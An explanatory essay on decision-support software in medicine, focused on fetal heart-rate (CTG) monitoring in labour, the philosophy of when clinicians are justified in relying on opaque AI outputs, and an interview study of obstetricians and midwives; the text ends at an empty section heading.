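# Decision support that leaves judgement to clinicians, and how clinicians come to rely on it

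## What decision support is, and how babies are monitored in labour

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional information, an estimate or advice but leaves the decision to them. It might list possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider or, more simply, sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate drops. In automation, the machine makes the decision, as when a thermostat switches on a boiler. The usual argument for choosing decision support over automation in medicine is that clinicians have information about the patient that the software lacks, and that they are accountable for the outcome.

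That case holds only if clinicians keep reasoning for themselves. A doctor who adopts every output has handed over the decision, whatever the hospital's policy on professional judgement. Whether clinicians keep reasoning depends on the tools as well as the people. The monitoring of babies' heart rates in labour is a good setting in which to examine this, because software has read these recordings for decades and the staff who read them by eye disagree often enough to make a second opinion from a machine appealing.

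### Support and replacement

The idea of supporting judgement without replacing it comes from business computing. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) complained that fifteen years of computers in companies had done little to improve how managers make decisions. They thought this was because nobody had sorted decisions by how much judgement they need. To do so, they drew on the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of problem solving: noticing that there is a problem ("intelligence"), working out possible responses ("design") and picking one ("choice").

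Gorry and Morton call a decision structured when someone can write rules for all three phases. Reordering stock is the standard example. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to buy and the order goes out. Buying another company is unstructured because no rule covers when to look, what to offer or whether to sign, so the computer can supply only data and useful ways of displaying it. Gorry and Morton saw the most promise in decisions that fall between the two, where rules cover some phases and a manager has to handle the rest.

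They also expected the boundary to move. Reordering stock had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, until a formula did it better on average. This did not worry them, because they thought managers would never run out of unsolved problems. They also wanted managers to learn from the tools. A good system would give the manager a better understanding of how decisions affect results, even where it could not structure the decision.

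By the end of the decade, the contrast had become a slogan. In *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, Scott Morton (1978), the Morton of the earlier paper, distinguished computers that make decisions, such as credit checks or the running of a refinery, from computers that support them. He used chess as an example. Because programs of the time played the middle game poorly, he proposed that the computer offer a stock of great openings, point out only obvious moves and traps in the middle game while the human player thought, and take over the endgame. Programs now play all three phases better than any person, so the example now shows how the boundary between supporting decisions and making them can move.

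Keen and Scott Morton (1978) wrote the field's textbook, and many definitions of decision support followed. The research firm INPUT (1981) collected several, including one that gave the aim as to "support, rather than replace, management judgment". A year later Ginzberg and Stohr, in *Decision Support Systems*, objected that the newer definitions focused on a system's components or how people built it, rather than on the decision. Their own definition covers computer systems that help with decisions where full automation is either not possible or not desirable. If automation is only not possible yet, support is a stopgap, and the human role shrinks as the software improves. Anyone who considers automation undesirable needs a reason for keeping the human role that would still hold with better software.

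Medicine took up the same idea at about the same time, and partly through the same people. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker trace the call for computers to augment doctors' reasoning to the early 1970s, and describe Gorry as a critic of the older flowchart methods. But the programs that followed mostly worked as consultants, giving advice that doctors could either follow or ignore. The best documented is INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine that a team at the University of Pittsburgh began in the early 1970s.

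Miller (2010), who joined the INTERNIST-1 project as a medical student, describes how the program worked in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. For each disease, the team listed the findings reported in the medical literature, 85 on average, and gave each finding two numbers. "Evoking strength", from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding points to the disease. "Frequency", from 1 to 5, measured how many patients with the disease have the finding. For alcoholic hepatitis, recent vomiting scored 4 for frequency because most patients with the disease vomit, but 0 for evoking strength because vomiting has too many other causes to suggest the disease. The program combined these numbers to rank possible diseases and worked towards one or more diagnoses.

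Doctors spent 60 to 90 minutes on a single case, mostly describing the patient in the program's vocabulary of some 5,000 findings and then watching the program work. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) concluded that this model of diagnostic support was one reason so few doctors had taken up expert systems. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (Shortliffe, 1991) summarised their argument as being that such an oracle wastes physicians' skill at observing patients and gives them too little control over the exchange. Miller later argued more bluntly that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case turns difficult.

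Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the knowledge base but changed the doctor's role. A doctor could look up the most common findings in a rare disease, or enter four findings and see which conditions might link them. The doctor could also enter a suspected diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were missing, and which were worth checking next. This last use was an early form of what designers call critiquing. Each of these tasks took seconds or minutes.

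A program's ability to explain its advice did not ensure that doctors would use it. MYCIN, a program from the same period that gave advice on infections, could explain its reasoning on request, but its designers admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that nobody ever used it routinely to care for patients.

In the United States the distinction between support and replacement now has legal weight. A 2016 act of Congress exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. One condition, quoted in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, with the intent that they do not rely primarily on it. According to the National Law Review, the agency also considers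 how little time the clinician has and how far the software automates the task. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists a further condition, that the software must not analyse a pattern or signal from a signal-acquisition system. A recording of a baby's heartbeat appears to be such a signal, so software that interprets one would seem to fall outside the exemption even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

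### What a CTG trace shows

During labour, a baby gets its oxygen from the mother's blood through the placenta and umbilical cord. Contractions squeeze the vessels that feed the placenta, and sometimes the cord, so the supply repeatedly dips and recovers for hours. Most babies have the reserves to cope. If the dips come too close together, or the baby started with little in reserve, oxygen runs short (hypoxia), acid builds up in the blood (acidosis) and the brain may suffer permanent damage. *Fetal-maternal monitoring in the age of artificial intelligence and computer-aided decision support* (Georgieva, Abry and colleagues, 2022) describes babies who reach the delivery ward in good condition and are born hours later with neurological injuries. Delivering the baby sooner by caesarean section can prevent this, but the operation has risks for the mother, the baby and later pregnancies.

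Staff monitor the baby's heart rate during labour because no instrument in ordinary use measures the oxygen in the baby's brain. Cardiotocography (CTG) continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions and shows them as a trace. An ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen detects the heartbeat, and a second sensor detects the contractions. If the signal is poor, staff can attach an electrode to the baby's scalp. The alternative to CTG is to listen to the heartbeat at intervals with a handheld device. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends this for women at low risk, at least once every 15 minutes in the first stage of established labour, because continuous CTG may lead to extra interventions that outweigh its benefits. It recommends offering CTG to women with risk factors such as a previous caesarean, a baby that is not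 growing well, an epidural, or a fever in labour. NICE estimates that its monitoring guideline affects more than half a million women a year in England and Wales.

Readers of a trace look for four things in the heart rate. The baseline is the average rate over ten minutes when the rate is stable. Variability is the small, constant wobble around the baseline, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest rate within a minute. Accelerations are rises of at least 15 beats a minute that last at least 15 seconds, and they are generally a sign of a healthy baby. Decelerations are dips of more than 15 beats a minute that last at least 15 seconds, and their meaning depends on timing. Early decelerations begin and end with the contraction and are benign. Variable decelerations have no fixed timing relative to the contraction. They are very common and usually come from pressure on the umbilical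 cord. Late decelerations reach their lowest point more than 20 seconds after the contraction's peak and are associated with a shortage of oxygen.

NICE turns these features, together with the contractions, into a colour code.

| Feature | White | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes | 5 or more in 10 minutes with less rest between them, or a contraction of 2 minutes or longer | (no red level) |
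| Baseline (beats a minute) | Stable, 110 to 160 | 100 to 109; or up by 20 or more since labour began or since the last hourly review; or impossible to determine | Below 100 or above 160 |
| Variability (beats a minute) | 5 to 25 | Below 5 for 30 to 50 minutes, or above 25 for up to 10 minutes | Below 5 for more than 50 minutes, above 25 for more than 10 minutes, or a smooth wave-like (sinusoidal) pattern |
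| Decelerations | None, early, or variable without worrying features | Variable with worrying features: repetitive for under 30 minutes, or occasional for over 30 | Repetitive variable with worrying features for over 30 minutes; any late deceleration; a sustained sudden slowing or a single dip of 3 minutes or more |

Worrying features of a variable deceleration include lasting more than a minute and returning slowly to the baseline. A trace with four whites is "normal", one amber makes it "suspicious", and one red or two ambers make it "pathological".

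Clinicians use more than the label to decide what happens next. A midwife stays with the woman throughout labour and makes a full assessment every hour, covering the trace, the mother's temperature and pulse, the progress of labour and any meconium (the baby's first stool, which can be a sign of trouble when it appears in the waters). A second clinician then reviews the assessment at the bedside, which is known as "fresh eyes". If the trace is suspicious and there are added risk factors, the midwife seeks urgent review from an obstetrician (a doctor who specialises in pregnancy and birth) or a senior midwife. If the trace is pathological, both should come. They look for a cause, try simple remedies such as moving the woman off her back or stopping a drug that strengthens contractions, and consider bringing the birth forward. The woman's preferences are taken into account at each step. NICE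 states that heart-rate monitoring is not a standalone diagnostic test and that its guideline does not override the professional's responsibility to decide for the individual.

### Why readers disagree and alarms are often false

People apply these exact-looking thresholds by eye to a paper strip or its image on a screen. The strip runs at one centimetre a minute, so the 20 seconds that help to separate a late deceleration from a variable one take up about three millimetres. Two midwives who place the peak of a blurred contraction slightly differently can disagree about whether the deceleration is late. If the rest of the trace is normal, one will then classify it as pathological and the other as normal.

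Poor signals make this worse. Georgieva and colleagues list frequent signal loss, noise and confusion between the mother's heartbeat and the baby's. According to NICE, apparent accelerations in the pushing stage are most likely to be the mother's pulse, so a sign that seems reassuring can come from the mother rather than the baby. Clinicians also need to consider context, because variability falls when a baby sleeps or after the mother has had opioids. A baseline of 105 is amber in the table, yet NICE advises carrying on as usual if it has been stable throughout labour, the variability is normal and there are no variable or late decelerations.

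The thresholds rest on little evidence, which Georgieva and colleagues trace to subjective clinical experience and animal studies. They also doubt that "increased" and "decreased" adequately describe variability, a complex pattern that loses most of its predictive information when readers reduce it to those two terms. The rules change too, as when NICE made all late decelerations red in November 2025, after its December 2022 guideline had classed some as amber (NICE, 2022).

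False alarms would be common even if readers agreed perfectly, because serious harm is rare. Suppose that in 10,000 labours 20 babies are dangerously short of oxygen, and a reader flags 16 of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. That gives 16 true alarms and 998 false ones, so about one alarm in 63 is right. Halving the rate of wrong flags raises this only to about one in 32. The same arithmetic applies to any software, and a clinician who has learned from experience that alarms are usually wrong is correct.

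### Two kinds of software

Dawes-Redman analysis checks traces taken before labour begins against a set of criteria. McCormack (2026), in *Dawes Redman Antenatal Computerised CTG Analysis*, sets out how midwives and doctors in one part of the Welsh health service should use it. The analysis will not start until the midwife enters the length of the pregnancy. The mother has a button for marking events. The computer compares the trace with the criteria after ten minutes of recording, and then every two minutes for up to an hour. If the trace passes, the report reads "criteria met" and the midwife may stop, provided that a look at the trace confirms the result and there are no other concerns. If it has not passed after 60 minutes, the printout reads "criteria not met" and gives code numbers for the reasons. The twelve codes include ones for large decelerations, no accelerations, and a heart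 rate outside the normal range.

The program tests for normality and does not diagnose. A failure means that an hour's recording has not shown the baby to be well, and a senior midwife or senior obstetric doctor must then review the trace and the whole pregnancy. Some codes are much more serious than others. Staff may ignore "baseline fitting is uncertain" if all else is normal, while a sinusoidal rhythm calls for immediate action. One of the measurements, short-term variation, captures changes of a few thousandths of a second in the interval between heartbeats, which are too small to see on paper. Some other measurements share a name with something clinicians judge by eye but are defined differently. For example, the program counts a rise of at least about 10 beats a minute as an acceleration, while NICE requires 15, so a midwife and the software can count accelerations differently without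 either being wrong.

McCormack's instructions recommend the analysis as an objective source of numeric facts, in place of opinion, that draws on a database of 100,000 traces. But they warn in capital letters against relying on it alone, since it may miss abnormal patterns that an expert would see. A midwife who disagrees with the printout must take the matter to a senior colleague, and the analysis must not be used once contractions start.

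Labour needs different software, and some programs for it, such as INFANT, apply rules to the same features that clinicians read. OxSys, from the University of Oxford, is an attempt to learn from records of past births which features of a trace are associated with harm, and to combine them with facts about the mother and the labour. OxSys 1.5, a prototype from 2017, raises an alarm if the opening stretch of trace lacks the usual signs of a healthy baby, or if "decelerative capacity", an average measure of all the slowing of the heart across a stretch of trace, is high. The threshold for decelerative capacity changes if the mother has pre-eclampsia (a disorder of pregnancy with high blood pressure) or if there is thick meconium in the waters, so the same trace can set off an alarm in one labour and not in another.

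An obstetrician can check "no accelerations" against the paper trace in a few seconds, but nobody can check a decelerative capacity that way. It is even harder to check the output of AI-driven CTG, which is machine-learning software that estimates the risk to the baby from the trace and sometimes clinical facts.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and it is clearest when the clinician's own judgement would have been right. For example, a midwife might see the baby's heart rate dip late after each contraction and be about to call the obstetrician. But the screen shows a low risk, so the midwife waits for the next hourly review, and the baby is short of oxygen the whole time.

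Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong. For example, an obstetrician takes a flat stretch of trace to mean that the baby is asleep. The software raises an alarm because the baseline has also been gradually rising, and the two together do suggest trouble. The obstetrician has already dismissed four false alarms on this shift and dismisses this one too.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a midwife on a busy night might see a green light on the monitor and write "CTG normal" in the notes without reading the trace or taking the woman's temperature. Skipping those checks is automation bias even if the baby is well, but it becomes over-reliance only when the green light is wrong.

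Recognising either error in practice requires knowing whether the advice was right and what the clinician would have concluded without it. This information is seldom available on a labour ward. When an alarm leads to a caesarean and the baby is born healthy, the baby's condition does not show whether the alarm was false or the operation came in time.

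## When is a clinician justified in believing a machine's output?

A clinician who cannot tell whether an alarm is right still has to decide how far to believe it. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, asks what makes such a belief justified. A belief can be justified without being right, as when a doctor acts on a result from a good laboratory that has made a rare mistake. A lucky guess is right but not justified. Philosophers worked out most of the relevant ideas by thinking about when to believe other people. How much weight clinicians should give a machine's advice is a newer question. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) wrote that it deserved more attention.

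### Believing without the evidence

Everyone believes far more than they could check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives two examples of beliefs that Hardwig held without having the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. Such beliefs can still be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for them. A patient with good reasons to think that a cardiologist has investigated properly therefore has good reasons to believe the diagnosis. Those reasons are about the cardiologist and are not medical evidence for the diagnosis. They can be good reasons even if the patient could not carry out the tests, judge the results or follow the explanation. Someone who could not reach or check a judgement without its source is epistemically dependent on that source. A patient who asks other doctors about the cardiologist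 is still dependent, now on those doctors as well.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. The layperson should therefore usually defer, even if the objection still seems good. Hardwig makes an exception for reasons to doubt the expert as a witness, such as a financial interest in the answer or a wish to protect colleagues.

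Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig argues that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any one member.

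This argument does not apply straightforwardly to CTG software. It is mainly about laypeople and experts, and a midwife who has read thousands of traces is not a layperson. Hardwig points out that peers can test each other's arguments, so they have less need to take them on authority. He also requires every chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. If machine-learning software puts a baby's risk at 12%, its developers know how they trained it and how often it was right about past labours, but nobody has weighed the reasons for giving this baby 12%. The midwife can therefore only justify believing the figure by having reason to think that the software is usually right.

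### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and on a chair not to collapse. Many philosophers hesitate to call this trust. The equivalent for beliefs is epistemic reliance, which means accepting a claim because it comes from a source that is usually right. Epistemic trust also involves expecting something of the source, such as good will or honesty. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* gives the example of a doctor who says that vaccines are safe and who is competent, honest and well-meaning towards patients.

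McCraw (2014), in *Virtue Epistemology, Testimony, and Trust*, distinguishes trusting a person from accepting what they say. For McCraw, trusting someone on a question means believing what they say, relying on them for it, and having confidence in them as an authority on that question. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a friend tells you that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. You accept the statement but don't rely on your friend for it, because you already knew it. Similarly, a midwife who reads a trace as normal and then sees "low risk" on the screen accepts the output without relying on it, though she may write the same thing in the notes as a midwife who relies on it completely and would have accepted whatever the screen showed.

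Combes (2016), in *McCraw on the Nature of Epistemic Trust*, objects that epistemic trust is only a belief that a source's good record supports confidence in its current claims. If so, nothing prevents us from trusting software. Sanford Goldberg's *Relying on Others* (2010) distinguishes people from instruments. Goldberg argues that when a hearer accepts testimony, how well founded the resulting belief is depends partly on how well the speaker formed theirs. Goldberg treats a clock differently because it has no beliefs. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley similarly argues that patients and doctors can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and that relying on them in place of doctors could reduce trust in medical care.

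The distinction affects what a clinician should check, even if the dispute is partly over a word. Hardwig's reasons for doubting a witness apply to the company that sells the software and the hospital that buys it, but not directly to the software, which has no financial interests or colleagues to protect. A clinician who relies on a risk score also trusts people to have reported its failures as well as its successes, and to have installed the version they tested.

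### Whether a good record is enough

Philosophers call a system opaque, or a black box, if nobody can follow how it gets from input to output. Many machine-learning systems are opaque even to their developers. A deep neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of a great many connections until its outputs fit the training data. Its developers can look up each strength but may still be unable to explain why one trace scored higher than another.

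A good record is enough to justify belief, according to Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that clinicians are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a black-box system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff need not know how it arrives at a dose, but there must be grounds for calling it reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

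- checks of the software against known solutions and experimental data;
- tests of whether its results reflect the real problem or are an artefact of the model;
- a history of success and failure with the methods used to build it;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace such grounds. If a second program draws a heat map of the parts of a trace that most affected the score, the clinician needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program is opaque too. They are not consistent about transparency, however. They present their view as not requiring it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a later paper, concedes that such explanations only approximate what the black box does, but argues that they can still make clinicians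 and AI more accurate together and help clinicians justify their decisions.

The history of medicine gives some support to judging by results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain how it stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. If testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, choosing a system that is easier to understand but less accurate will harm patients.

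Some writers call that choice a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate program does no good if clinicians ignore it. But MYCIN could explain its advice and never came into routine use, so clinicians may not use an interpretable system either.

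A more serious difficulty is that a record is an average over past cases, and the next patient may not resemble them. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a subtler case, in which a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It did so because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the score to decide who could safely go home would have put these patients in danger.

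Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders of black boxes reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which was all its data could show. The mistake, they say, would be using it to decide who needs care, and a hospital could avoid that by using a system only for the task it was tested on. This is a good reply, but it shows that a system's record justifies belief only about cases and uses like those in the record. Opacity matters because it makes it harder to notice when a case is different. In a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

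### Facts that undercut a belief

Begley, Begley and Smith apply the idea of an epistemic defeater to fetal monitoring in *Shared decision-making and maternity care in the deep learning age*. A defeater is a fact that, if you learned it, would show that you did not know something you thought you knew. Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment because it pays better. The treatment may happen to be the best one, and the patient may have good reason to believe that it is. But the patient does not know this, because the recommendation was not based on the medical evidence.

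Some defeaters are transparent, meaning a clinician could discover them with enough effort or honesty. A doctor might realise, for example, that fear of a lawsuit prompted the advice to operate. The inner workings of a deep neural network can be a source of opaque defeaters, which no amount of effort by the clinician would reveal. Begley and colleagues add a further kind of defeater. Training the same network twice on the same data, from different random starting values, produces different internal features but equally good predictions. They call such a model underdetermined, and infer that a clinician cannot claim to know that an output relates to this woman and baby, because it might relate to something that merely produces the same data.

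That last requirement seems too strict. Two obstetricians can correctly judge a trace by attending to different features, and this doesn't mean that neither knows the answer. The worry matters in practice if two networks that agree on past labours disagree on new ones. Developers can test for this.

Begley and colleagues' most useful idea is the inherited defeater, a reason to doubt clinicians' judgements that also applies to software trained on them. Developers often train software on traces that clinicians have classified, so it learns the clinicians' mistakes along with their skill, including any mistakes that came from fear of litigation or a shortage of staff. These mistakes become harder to see because the software's output looks like an objective measurement. Begley and colleagues cite a review which found that continuous CTG tends to lead to more caesareans than listening at intervals,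 without reducing deaths or cerebral palsy, and they therefore regard clinicians' CTG readings as a poor model for software to copy.

Begley and colleagues consider two other ways to train the software. Developers could let it group similar traces without any labels from clinicians, but someone would still have to decide where one group ends and what each group means. Developers could also train it on what happened to the mother and baby, as the developers of OxSys did. This avoids copying clinicians' readings, but clinicians' actions still affect the outcomes. If a frightening trace leads to a quick caesarean and a healthy baby, the trace looks harmless in the data, just as asthma did in the pneumonia records. Data free of this effect would have to come from labours in which someone recorded a trace and nobody acted on it. Begley and colleagues doubt that enough such labours exist, and they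 see ethical problems in using data from any that do.

When a system has a good record, a clinician or hospital can ask what the developers counted as a right answer. A system that agrees with experts 95% of the time could be much worse at detecting babies in danger. None of this shows that a given system is unreliable.

### Whether to defer to a more accurate system

If the software has a good record and no known defeaters, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory of epistemic authority suggests that a less accurate clinician should simply adopt its output. An epistemic authority is a person or system whose judgement others have reason to accept in place of their own. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that if you judge someone more likely than you to be right about a question, their testimony should replace your own reasons for and against. This replacement is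 called pre-emption. You keep those reasons and may use them on other questions, because pre-emption extends only as far as the person's authority. For example, an authority on whether a baby is short of oxygen may not be an authority on whether to operate.

Zagzebski's theory is about people, but it may fit machines better than its discussion of testimony suggests. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that the first cases in Zagzebski's book do not involve testimony. In them, one person trusts another's way of forming beliefs in some area more than their own. A clinician could similarly judge that the software's method of reading traces is better than their own.

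A simple argument supports replacing your own reasons with a source's judgement instead of just adding that judgement to them. If you always follow a source that is right nine times out of ten, you will be right just as often. If you sometimes overrule it, you will do worse unless you can identify enough of its errors. Philosophers disagree about how widely this replacement, called pre-emption, should apply. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that replacing all of one's earlier reasons has problematic results, and *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects pre-emption as a general policy. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version that permits disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

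Whether a clinician should defer to the software depends partly on whether the two make the same mistakes. In an example with invented numbers, 100 babies in 10,000 labours (1%) are dangerously short of oxygen. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it raises an alarm for 80 of them. Its specificity is 90%, so it also raises a false alarm for 990 of the other 9,900 babies. After an alarm from the software, the chance that the baby is in danger is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%. The clinician is less accurate, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%.

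Now suppose the clinician reads the trace without seeing the software's output, and the two err independently. Then the clinician is no more likely to raise an alarm when the software does than when it doesn't, both among babies in danger and among the rest.

| AI | Clinician | Babies in danger | Other babies | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 56 | 198 | 22% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 24 | 792 | 2.9% |
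| No alarm | Alarm | 14 | 1,782 | 0.8% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 6 | 7,128 | 0.08% |

The same figures come from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Before any alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. An AI alarm is eight times as likely for a baby in danger as for a baby who is not (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 8 to 99. A clinician's alarm is 3.5 times as likely (70% against 20%), so it raises the odds further, to 28 to 99, which is a 22% chance of danger.

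A clinician who replaces their own reading with the AI's output will estimate the risk at 7.5% after every AI alarm. That estimate is correct on average, but it is much too low when their own reading agrees with the alarm and too high when it does not. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the estimate, provided that the two make errors on different cases.

If the clinician sees the AI alarm first and copies it, the second alarm adds no information. Every AI alarm, true or false, is now matched by a clinician's alarm, so the chance of danger is still 7.5%. The notes record two opinions even though only one reading took place. Milder influence also makes the clinician's agreement less informative. If seeing the alarm leads the clinician to agree with half of the false alarms instead of a fifth, while still agreeing with 70% of the true ones, two alarms mean a risk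 of about 10%.

The clinician and the software are unlikely to be fully independent, since both work from the same trace and a poor signal can cause both to err. They are even less independent if the software learned from clinicians' classifications, because it will then tend to be wrong where clinicians are wrong, and agreement between the two will be weaker evidence than it seems.

In the same example, if the clinician raises an alarm and the AI does not, the risk is 0.8%, which is lower than before anyone looked at the trace. A clinician who stuck to their own reading in that case would be overrating it. Acting only when both raise an alarm would cut false alarms from 990 to 198, but would find only 56 of the babies in danger instead of 80. The right rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a baby in danger than to operate needlessly. These calculations also require error rates that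 clinicians seldom know, and experiments are needed to show whether people can combine their judgement with a machine's this well.

### Disagreement between clinician and machine

Bjerring and Busch hold that medical practitioners have an epistemic obligation to bring their verdicts into line with those of a superior AI system (quoted in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*). But they also argue that a practitioner who follows a black box cannot explain the recommendation to the patient, which undermines patient-centred care. They allow other considerations, including the patient's values, to override the obligation. Begley and colleagues add inherited defeaters to these considerations.

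Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a patient's skin differently but with similar confidence. They grant that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, especially for a novice, because it has probably learned from several experts. But if the algorithm is opaque, the dermatologist has only its track record to go on and no way to judge how much weight its answer should have. A human colleague could point to the irregular border of a mole, and the dermatologist could look again.

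Pozzi and colleagues object that these discussions assume there is one right answer and somebody has missed it. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary program that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to watch the patient closely without treatment. The program has compared the patient with similar patients, while the doctor has seen that the patient is stable and heard about their bad experiences with blood thinners. Clinical guidelines allow both choices. Knowing whether the doctor or the program is more accurate in general does not settle what to do here, partly because they use different information.

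Pozzi and colleagues think that always letting the physician overrule the AI would be no better. They also reject Kempt and Nagel's proposed rule of asking a second physician whenever the AI and the first physician disagree. Each response suits some cases. They argue that a disagreement can be useful in itself, and that the AI and the physician may both be wrong or partly right.

### From believing an output to acting on it

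Even a clinician who is fully justified in believing an output may not be justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma make this point themselves, with the example of an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once because the infection can kill. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never fall ill. Both groups accept the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe.

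The value judgement can also be inside the software. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses the example of Watson for Oncology. A program that ranks treatments by how long patients are likely to live puts length of life first, though some patients would accept a shorter life with less suffering. McDougall worries that such fixed and hidden values would undermine shared decisions between clinician and patient, replacing "doctor knows best" with "computer knows best".

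Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that this confuses advice with decisions. A program can advise on the evidence and leave the doctor and patient free to decide. Durán and Jongsma likewise suggest that software list several suitable treatments so that the patient has a real choice. Begley and colleagues doubt that such tools so easily remain advisory. They argue that hospitals brought in CTG to aid decisions and it became a "decider", so an obstetrician may now quickly order a caesarean on the trace alone. If an ordinary trace can have that effect, a more accurate risk score could have a stronger one.

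Critics of black boxes also argue that doctors cannot be responsible for outputs they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is limited, because a radiologist can examine and argue about an MRI image, whereas a bare risk score leaves nothing to examine except the trace it came from. Clinicians can take responsibility for a judgement about the baby if they have read that trace independently. Otherwise, they can take responsibility for little more than their decision to rely on the score.

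In shared decisions, the woman in labour depends on the clinician much as the clinician depends on the software. For example, during a very long labour, the clinical signs may suggest a caesarean while the baby's heart rate remains normal and the woman wants to continue. Begley and colleagues hold that clinicians have a duty of care towards her knowledge as well as her health, so they should tell her about any relevant defeaters (reasons to doubt a belief) that they recognise. On this view, a clinician who passes on a risk score should also tell her, if they know, how often such alarms are false and what the software was trained to predict. Begley and colleagues extend the duty to anyone who helps produce the training data, including a midwife who classified traces for a developer years earlier.

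## What obstetricians and midwives say about AI monitoring

Clinicians have their own standards for deciding when to believe a risk score, and these may differ from the philosophers'. The most detailed account is *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024), for which Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England. The obstetricians ranged from trainees to consultants, the most senior hospital doctors. The researchers recruited participants by writing to hospitals, advertising on social media, using contacts in the National Health Service (NHS) and asking participants to suggest others. The interviews took place online during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly during breaks in the working day, and lasted 52 minutes on average.

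OxSys, the Oxford system that combines the CTG trace with clinical facts, was still in development, so participants had to imagine using it. The interviewer first asked how participants decide when to intervene in labour, what CTG adds, and what would make it more trustworthy. The interviewer then briefly described OxSys and asked how it might change their decisions, what they would need to know about it, and what worried them. Participants heard about OxSys just after discussing the faults of ordinary CTG, which it is meant to correct, and this order may have made them more favourable to it.

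The researchers used thematic analysis, labelling passages of the transcripts by topic and looking for themes that recurred across interviews. They stopped after thirteen interviews because they judged that more would add nothing new. This method can show what concerns clinicians have and how they reason about them, but not how common each view is in the profession. The study was also part of the project to build OxSys, and Georgieva leads the Oxford group behind the system.

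### Accuracy and the whole clinical picture

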